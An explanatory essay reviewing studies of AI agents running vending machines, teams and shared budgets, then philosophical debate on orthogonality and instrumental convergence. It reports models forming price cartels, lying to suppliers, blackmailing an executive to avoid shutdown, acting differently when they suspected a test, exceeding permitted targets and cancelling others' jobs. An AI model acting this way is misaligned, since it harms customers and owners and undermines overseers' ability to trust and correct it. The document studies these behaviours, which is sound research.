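A competitive version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' vending machines at the same location. The models can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" the model wrote, according to Futurism.

In a July game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), the others agreed, but Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it, but management never intervened. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5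 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

These habits change quickly between versions. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

Claude Fable 5 colluded while describing collusion as wrong. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In separate simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

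Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, whether or not it is the most harmful. Another possibility is that Fable 5 cared less because it knew nobody was real. It considered skipping a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In a November trial that covered a year of running a vending machine, its successor Fable 5.2 suspected throughout that it was being tested, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth.

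### Whose profit?

The models in these tests had no use for the money, and much of their conduct would have been bad for a real owner too. Suppose a refund costs $3, and one in ten customers who are refused it never comes back. If each of those lost customers would have brought in $60 of profit over the following years, refusing a refund saves $3 now but loses $6 on average later. A score based on the bank balance at the end of the year includes the $3 saving but leaves out most of the $6 loss. Price-fixing is also a crime in the United States, and the company would face the penalties. The models' conduct raised their scores more reliably than it would have benefited Vendings and Stuff.

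We can't say whether people would behave better. Andon Labs had one person play the original version of the test in 2025. That allows a rough comparison of earnings, but it is almost no evidence of how often human managers would lie if they were judged only on their bank balance.

Developers' own measurements can look more favourable than these. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, days before the Arena results drew attention. Both findings can be true, because a rate averaged over many kinds of task can fall while a model still deceives people in the few tasks where deception is profitable.

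### Shopkeepers that gave too much away

A year before Opus 5 ran its simulated machine, another Claude model failed in the opposite way. For Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's office. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the instructions, which told the model that it was the owner and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

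Staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. In about a month, the shop's worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Customers gained at the owner's expense. This doesn't look like greed, but it wasn't useful generosity either, since a shop that runs out of money can't serve anyone.

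Wall Street Journal reporters later exploited the same weakness. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a vending machine that went bankrupt after they manipulated the AI running it into giving away its whole stock. The AI-run shop that is the article's main subject was also losing money fast. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed real online businesses that AI agents had invented and were running for profit, including one that printed funeral programmes and had lost $503 after making two sales.

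These failures come partly from a lack of skill, and more capable agents may make fewer of them. The customers also differ. Real customers argue, flatter and play tricks, while an agent may find it easier to refuse simulated strangers it trades with by email. An agent can therefore be too lenient in one business and ruthless in another.

Losses can also push an agent towards worse conduct. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. They argue that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent uses, and that the available ways to recover them are often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. A struggling human manager may be tempted in the same way, but the experiments don't measure how many people would give in.

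### High prices without an agreement

The Arena models had to email each other to form a cartel, but *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents can reach high prices without exchanging messages. Agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over hundreds of rounds. Each agent saw past prices and profits and kept notes for itself. It was instructed to maximise its user's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices settled well above the competitive level, which benefited both sellers at the customers' expense.

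The mechanism is fear of a price war. Suppose two sellers each pay $1.50 per drink. Every day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if the prices match.

| Prices | Seller's daily profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge $2.15 | $32.50 |
| This seller charges $2.14, the other $2.15 | $64.00 |
| Both charge $1.55 in a price war | $2.50 |

Undercutting brings in an extra $31.50 on the first day. If the other seller responds with a lasting price war, it then costs $30 on every later day, so the seller who started it is worse off by the third day. Keeping the price high pays whenever

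δ > (*D* − *H*) / (*D* − *L*)

where *H* is the daily profit at the high price, *D* the profit on the day of undercutting, *L* the daily profit in the price war, and δ the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Here the threshold is 31.5 / 61.5, or about 0.51. A seller who values tomorrow's dollar at more than 51 cents should leave the price alone. Patience, which is usually a mark of good reasoning, makes this kind of collusion more stable.

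Fish and colleagues found signs of this reasoning in the agents' written plans, which included concerns about price wars, and in how the agents responded to a rival's price cut. The wording of the prompt also affected prices. Agents told that lower prices usually sell more units charged less, though still more than competition would produce. A harmless-sounding sentence in the prompt could therefore lead an owner's agent to charge higher prices, and a regulator looking for an agreement between the sellers would find none.

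People sometimes collude too. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler reviewed and ran experiments in which human players chose how much to produce without being able to talk. Pairs sometimes colluded, but groups of four or more hardly ever did. So two AI sellers that charge high prices are behaving much as two people might. The danger is that software may collude in more markets at once, and more consistently, than people would.

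### Blackmail to avoid being replaced

In the cases above, the money went to an owner or a customer. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested something closer to an agent's own interest. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

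The models in these runs also had an assigned goal that their replacement would not share, so they may have resisted replacement only to achieve that goal. The researchers tried to separate the two motives. Some models misbehaved when they faced replacement but had no conflict over goals, which looks more like self-interest. Some also leaked company secrets when there was a conflict over goals but no threat to the model. Misconduct almost disappeared when there was neither a threat nor a conflict.

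Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. It put the threat, the secret and the deadline in a handful of emails and closed off milder options, so a model trained on fiction could easily guess what was supposed to happen next. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged this and said they knew of no such case in real use. But in their experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5 per cent where it said it was being tested. We might expect the reverse if it had only been playing along with an obvious story. No one put human employees through an equivalent test, so we can't tell from these rates whether the models behaved worse than people would with their jobs at stake.

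Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this test. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, both released later, still lied to suppliers, so passing the blackmail test doesn't rule out subtler kinds of misconduct.

OpenAI uses a different test, informed by an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public release, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Overstepping lets a model complete the task, which improves its score and perhaps helps its user, but harms the owner of the system it had no permission to work on.

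### Teams in which nobody is responsible

A group of agents can gain at other people's expense even if no member intends to. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

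The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14, which would leave at least half of the sepsis patients to die.

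Single agents caught more cases than teams did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than 5 for the two weaker models. The second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A company couldn't have predicted a team's behavior from the model's capability or from the team's results on the other task.

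Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it once they had noticed. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety, but the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. This evidence is correlational, and the explanation worked less well for the news task.

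Each programmer's conduct was defensible, because an employee who rewrites colleagues' work without permission also causes trouble, and developers train models to stay within their instructions. But the combined result saved the hospital money at the patients' expense, which is greed in the ordinary sense, even though the agents gained nothing from it. The hospital may not have wanted this result, since it had asked for 95 per cent of cases to be caught.

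Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and had authority to change any part of it. The study covers only Claude models. Human organisations fail in similar ways, and the researchers cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster as an example, but no human teams did the same work, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

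### When every user has their own agent

The nine agents in those teams shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share a limited resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent, the agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they couldn't.

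This resembles a public goods game, but free-riding explains only part of the loss. In larger groups, many agents never acted at all, and much of the budget went to jobs that never finished. No agent was assigned to decide which jobs mattered most. When the researchers added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent.

Some agents took from others. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with these takeovers usually had better results for the group than runs of the same scenario without them, even though the takeovers look greedy. A user whose job disappeared overnight would still have reason to complain, because the agent that took the budget was acting for its own user, who had not asked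 it to cancel anyone's work.

In another setting, agents acting as personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, at least one edit overrode the request. The agents also often made unsupported claims about people. This happened in 58 per cent of runs with Opus 5, but Opus 5 also judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones.

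Many of the broken requests may have had little to do with selfishness, because the agent that placed the order often did so before a message about the request had reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the rule.

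The agents in a simulated clinic were, if anything, too considerate. Urgent patients could get a same-day appointment only if their agent moved someone with a routine booking, and Opus 5 often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. Separate agents got the urgent patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked in 70.5 per cent of cases, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent. Clear instructions to insist on a same-day visit, and two other rules about following through, raised the separate agents' success rate to 95.3 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues compared two ways of organising AI agents but didn't test human receptionists or assistants in any of the four settings, so the study doesn't show whether people would have shared the appointments better.

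## Would greater intelligence bring better values?

Among the most capable models in these tests, some lied for profit and others never did. An optimist can answer that none of them is a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds people in virtually every field, and that a superintelligence would be wise enough to want the right things. The argument has three premises:

1. A superintelligence would be much better than people at moral reasoning.
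2. Its reasoning would show it what is right.
3. Seeing what is right would move it to act.

The idea that greater intelligence brings better values is much older than AI. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) traces it to Socrates, who held that nobody knowingly does wrong, and to Kant, who based moral agency on rationality.

Philosophers who believe there are no objective moral facts reject the second premise, since reasoning can't find facts that don't exist. Followers of Hume reject the third, because they think knowing what is right motivates only those who already care about it. Most people would agree that a superintelligence could reason well about morality, but they disagree about whether "intelligence" in this debate includes questioning one's own goals.

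### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to instrumental rationality. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about maximising the number of paperclips in existence. The paperclip maximiser has since become the standard example of a highly intelligent machine with a worthless goal.

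The formula for expected utility shows why greater intelligence might not bring better values. Better prediction improves the probability estimates, P, and better planning finds actions with higher totals, but neither changes the utility function, U. Suppose a planner expects one use of a steelworks to produce 900 hospital beds and another to produce 40 million paperclips. It will choose whichever product U counts, and more intelligence would make it better at producing either one.

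Hume's view of motivation supports the thesis. He held that a belief, even a belief about what is good, can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth and still not be motivated to act on any of them.

But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a superintelligence might have another desire strong enough to override them. It might never form those beliefs, if high intelligence doesn't guarantee them. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet still steers the world towards a goal.

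Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows that he will mind the agony when it comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because he uses "intelligence" in his thesis to mean only skill at planning, and a man with this preference could still be excellent at that.

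The thesis has minor exceptions. For example, an intelligent agent that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only a claim about what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be far from easy.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a stronger form of the thesis, in which the only difficulty a strange goal poses for an intelligent agent is the work of pursuing it. He imagines an alien who offers people a million dollars for every paperclip, and people would have no trouble working out how to make a lot of them. The example shows that people can plan how to make paperclips when they want the money, but it doesn't show that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake.

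In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a way to close that gap. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task. Armstrong suggests building a single AI that contains both the threatened person and the one making the threat. A capable part would care only about avoiding punishment, while a simple part would measure progress towards some goal and punish failure. The whole system would then pursue whatever the simple part measured.

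Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any other final goal. For the AI systems that people could actually build, he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their goals very little, and he says his arguments make this more likely but don't prove it.

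Armstrong argues that anyone who disagrees must accept that a society could never build an efficient machine with certain goals, even if it badly wanted to and had a million years and huge resources. Anyone who thinks all superintelligences would converge on a few goals must also accept that a designer who expected this and tried to prevent it would fail.

He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If the Oracle were connected to a human-level AI that wanted paperclips, the pair would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. They would be as dangerous as a single mind with the same goal and abilities. But the example may not show what a wiser mind would want, because the part with the goal is no wiser than a person.

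### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is best known as part of an argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument's other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think both premises are true but can't be combined, because "intelligence" means something different in each.

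The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning more of the kind humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and change them. Orthogonality concerns instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a superintelligence like the general couldn't question its own goals, and they doubt that one like the foot soldier could threaten humanity. Superhuman Go programs, for example, are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

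Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI suppose that the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could never work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a child can see that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and may let the child win.

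Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument. The first is to assume that no goal is really better than another, so there is nothing to reflect on. They reply that nobody who warns of extinction has stated or defended that assumption. The second is to claim that a machine could see that its goal was wrong but have no motive to change it. They accept that this may be possible but think it needs a substantial defence of its own.

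Even if they are right, AI is not necessarily safe. They think a purely instrumental system could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they acknowledge that the extinction argument may still be sound.

### Can reason show that a goal is bad?

The Go program might well question its goal if morality is something an intelligent mind can discover. Moral realists believe there are objective moral facts. A superintelligence would presumably know that there is no largest prime number, though nobody can observe this, and a realist may ask why moral facts should be harder for it to learn. On this view, the man who ignores future Tuesdays is making a mistake that better reasoning would correct, because the day of the week makes no difference to how much an operation hurts. Wanting paperclips more than anyone's happiness would be a similar mistake.

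The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, though. The belief that there is a largest prime leads to a contradiction, which careful reasoning exposes. But an agent that wants only paperclips, and whose plans all serve that end, need not contradict itself. The realist therefore has to claim that reason can show that some ends aren't worth pursuing, even when pursuing them involves no contradiction. Philosophers who use "rational" to mean only "coherent" would reject that claim.

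Some arguments in Kant's tradition try to show that an agent with bad values contradicts itself. Armstrong mentions one by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that any consistent agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Roughly, he reasoned that every agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them, and it can't consistently claim that right as an agent while denying it to other agents. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A paperclip maximiser needs steel and electricity, but it can take both without believing that anyone ought to let it have them.

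Mark Waser, who discussed AI politicians with Pellissier, argued in 2008 that an AI would tend towards certain moralities if it started with mild constraints. If he is right, good values would depend partly on whoever sets those constraints.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to orthogonality on biological grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence always comes with values, and that a paperclip maximiser is therefore highly unrealistic. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values are fully separate in animals. But it doesn't show that more intelligence brings kinder values, because an animal such as a leopard uses what it learns to meet its own needs.

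### Understanding morality without caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Leonard Dung rejects the premise that seeing what is right would move a superintelligence to do it. He grants that it might answer moral questions better than anyone and write excellent papers on ethics. But the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and an agent can reason very well about morality without having a moral goal.

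An agent that wants only paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, since changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants their team to win. If the player came to want something else, they might join the other side, so the change would be bad by the standard of their current goal.

People sometimes change their deepest goals. Dung suggests that the drives for food and oxygen may be the closest human equivalent of an AI's final goal, and people don't revise those drives. But hunger strikers override the drive for food, sometimes on moral grounds, so people don't always act on their basic drives. Dung also suggests that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI even if they aren't in people.

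Dung considers a proposal from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. This would make understanding harder to separate from caring. If Railton is right, an immoral superintelligence would be unusual, though he doesn't call it impossible. Dung replies that moral ability is still different from moral motivation. That answers Railton only if a system can learn to recognise moral considerations without also learning to act on them, which is partly an empirical question.

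The most direct defence of the premise appeals to moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are moral facts, as moral realists believe, a superintelligence could presumably know them, and internalism seems to imply that it would be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent of specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the true share is probably smaller.

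Dung argues that even internalism offers no protection. Internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could explain why cruelty is wrong yet feel no reluctance to be cruel. They only deny that the professor sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong, rather than using the words as others do. They would likewise say that a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips has not made a real moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting."

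A realist can reply that the professor doesn't understand what cruelty is like for its victims, and that a superintelligence would. But the realist then has to show that no system could become powerful without that kind of understanding, which doesn't follow from internalism alone.

Dung's last argument is that reinforcement learning works with almost any reward. Some programs trained on video games learned to collect points by moving in endless circles, and their skill did not make the aim more sensible. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of real-world tasks from an arbitrary reward. He also doubts that the argument covers every other kind of training, which matters because language models learn from human writing before they receive any reward.

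### Why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, works through four things Müller and Cannon say a superintelligence might do:

- **It might be unable to reflect on its goals.** Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can do whatever people can.
- **It might be able to reflect but never do so.** He thinks this is uncertain and may depend on its design.
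- **It might reflect but never revise its goals.** He thinks this is close to the truth.
- **It might revise its goals but not act on the new ones.** He rules this out too, because he defines a goal as whatever the system acts to achieve.

He expects goals to last because an agent needs some standard for comparing them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser compares its current goal with preserving ecosystems. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake.

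The exceptions resemble bargaining. In one example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and any paperclips it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal leads to more paperclips.

Häggström gives a similar answer about the Go program. It could consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games of Go won, the thought is false, and a highly intelligent program would reject it. If "utility" means the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program could accept the thought and still not care.

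This shows that a very intelligent agent with a fixed and trivial goal is not a contradiction. But it assumes that the agent judges everything by that one goal, which a moral realist disputes. When a biologist asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström replied that an agent that came to see this was never really a paperclip maximiser. He now admits that this reasoning is slightly circular.

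His reply would fail if objective moral facts existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. The argument about extinction holds as long as there is some chance that the Tall Order is false. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the risk of catastrophe is zero if it is true and 10 per cent if it is false. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10, or 7 per cent. If the chance of its being true were 90 per cent, the overall risk would still be 1 per cent.

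The Tall Order might not protect people anyway. If the true morality required only maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure. Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong, in which an AI's goals drift towards one of a limited number of stable end points. Developers would then have to make sure that each system started close enough to a good end point.

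### From possible to likely

These replies are effective against the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be good, but they give much less evidence about how likely training is to produce a brilliant and callous agent. People can easily confuse the two questions, partly because "orthogonal" can suggest that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in practice.

Even if most possible goals would be bad for people, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence's goals probably would be, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Almost every possible sequence of a million letters is gibberish, but almost no published novel is, because novelists don't choose their letters at random. Developers also aim at particular goals, though they can miss. Armstrong says the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals.

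*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, then before releasing a system we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This conclusion is suitably modest, since it allows a developer to be fairly confident given good evidence about how training shaped the system.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical that training will produce catastrophic goals. In a well-known example of training gone wrong, a program that should have used keys to open chests learned to collect keys instead. The paper points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests is a mistake. But by Dung's distinction, being able to explain the mistake is evidence of the model's understanding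 rather than its goals. The paper's stronger point is that no known case of this kind comes close to the scale a catastrophe would require. It also notes that a system with bad goals may have a reason to hide them, which would make their absence hard to confirm.

Myers and Everett cite research finding that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to expensive safety training, because capable models that never had it, or were retrained to remove its effects, don't show the same agreement. Developers still have to train models to behave well, though greater capability may make that easier.

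### Intelligence and crime in people

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to commit less crime. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a review that found delinquents scored about half a standard deviation, or 7 to 8 IQ points, lower than others.

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), the largest study here, linked the military test results of 700,514 Swedish men, taken at about age 18, to court records of violent crime between 1973 and 2009. The test scale ran from 1 to 9, with an average of 5. Among the pairs of brothers in the sample, men who were never convicted scored 5.2 on average and men with a violent conviction scored 3.8.

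Family background could cause both low scores and crime, so the researchers compared brothers. Among half-brothers raised apart, the link between score and conviction was about 89 per cent as strong as without pairing brothers. It was 72 per cent as strong among half-brothers raised together and 53 per cent among full brothers. Errors in the test explain some of this decline, but Frisell and colleagues calculate that the test would have to be improbably unreliable for errors to explain all of it. Something that brothers share, such as upbringing or genes, therefore accounts for part of the link.

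These figures are easier to judge as risks. Among the full brothers, 6.6 per cent had a violent conviction. If a man has that risk, the unpaired figures imply a risk of about 3.0 per cent for a man scoring two points higher. The comparison of full brothers implies about 4.4 per cent, so a real difference remains even between men with the same parents.

The study measured convictions for violence rather than greed, and it offers no evidence about fraud or legal ways of gaining at other people's expense. Clever offenders might also avoid conviction more often, although the researchers note that earlier studies found a link between intelligence and crimes people admitted to.

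The likely causes don't apply to machines in any simple way. Someone who does well at school has easier ways to earn money and more to lose by going to prison. An AI system has no career or family to lose. If it wanted developers to keep using it, it would have a reason to behave well, but only when they might notice.

Farrington, Ttofi and Piquero (2016), in *Risk, promotive, and protective factors in youth offending*, found in a long-running study of London boys that high intelligence protected against the effects of poor child-rearing. A model's closest equivalent to child-rearing is its training. If the comparison held, bad training would affect a more intelligent model less, but such a model could just as easily learn the wrong lesson more thoroughly.

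Most of the men in these studies also shared feelings such as sympathy, shame and a wish to belong. Intelligence may help people act on such feelings, by letting them foresee who will get hurt, without creating the feelings. Research on psychopathy gives this view some support. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reports that the association between psychopathy and measured intelligence is generally weak. Contrary to an early theory, psychopaths don't seem to be cleverer than other people, but high intelligence doesn't reliably prevent psychopathy either.

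People's treatment of pigs shows that a large advantage in intelligence need not make the stronger party considerate, even when it understands the harm. *Quick pig based intuition pump on superintelligence* puts the number of pigs killed in 2025 at 1.48 billion. People are far more intelligent than pigs, and many know that pigs suffer, but most have not stopped eating them. We can't infer from this how an AI would treat people, since humans evolved to eat meat and AI did not.

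### What people assume about intelligent machines

Many people seem to assume that intelligence and goodness are connected. Myers and Everett tested for this assumption in nine experiments with 3,895 participants, mostly British. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In one experiment, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated the intelligence of Tom or OmegaAI as extremely high, and others read that experts had rated it as very low. Those who read the high rating judged Tom or OmegaAI to be more moral than the others did, although the description mentioned only reasoning, knowledge and problem-solving.

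In another experiment, 739 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a sudden improvement. Some read that a pill had raised Tom's intelligence from very low to superhuman, or that a breakthrough in machine learning had done the same for OmegaAI. In this group, ratings of OmegaAI's morality rose by about 1.1 points, and Tom's by about 0.2.

"Moral" could mean knowing the rules or caring about them, so participants in later experiments rated each separately. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. In an experiment with 362 people, greater intelligence raised ratings of moral understanding by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI. It also raised ratings of moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. Participants trusted OmegaAI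 much more after its intelligence increased, but their trust in Tom hardly changed.

It is reasonable to expect moral understanding to rise with intelligence. The rise in motivation is harder to justify, because the definition of intelligence did not specify the AI's goals. The starting point may have exaggerated this rise, since people may doubt that a very unintelligent AI can care about anything. Some of the increase would then reflect a new belief that OmegaAI could have motives at all. Participants who rate the same system twice may also feel that the researchers expect their answers to change.

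The last experiment asked 365 people directly what the improvement would change. On average, they expected it to increase moral motivation in both Tom and OmegaAI. They expected OmegaAI to become more trustworthy but also more dangerous. Results on danger varied across the nine experiments. All nine used short written descriptions, and people who have worked with a capable AI system for months might judge it differently.

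Myers and Everett point out that the assumption may be roughly right about current models, because the most capable ones have also had the most safety training. They worry that people who credit intelligence for these models' good behaviour will see less need for that training, and that policymakers will be less inclined to require it.

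## Could a perfectly rational machine still be greedy?

Even if the orthogonality thesis is right, some of what a superintelligence would do may be predictable. Hall pointed out that resources help with most goals, so a machine could have good reason to take more than its share even if nobody had given it the goal of getting rich.

How much a perfectly rational machine would risk for more of a resource depends on how it values each extra unit. Suppose an agent holds 1 unit and can stake it on a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of paying 100 units and otherwise pays nothing. The table compares two agents, where *r* is the amount an agent ends up with.

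| Agent | Utility | Value of keeping 1 unit | Value of gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | *r* | 1 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | Gamble |
| Cautious agent | *r* / (*r* + 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 × 100/101 ≈ 0.1 | Keep |

Both agents choose the option with the higher expected utility, so both are fully rational in the instrumental sense. They act differently because their goals differ. The maximiser values its hundredth unit as much as its first. The cautious agent's utility can never exceed 1 and is already half that, so it has little to gain and a lot to lose.

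But the cautious agent can still be unfair. If it could take the 100 units without risk, its utility would rise from 0.5 to about 0.99, and nothing in its goal would stop it from taking them from someone else.

### Why most goals favour more resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in two papers in 2008 and returned to it in 2012. Bostrom summarises it as the claim that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

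Bostrom agrees with the basic idea but thinks "drive" wrongly suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns because not filing causes trouble that interferes with other things they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to file. He calls his own version the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones.

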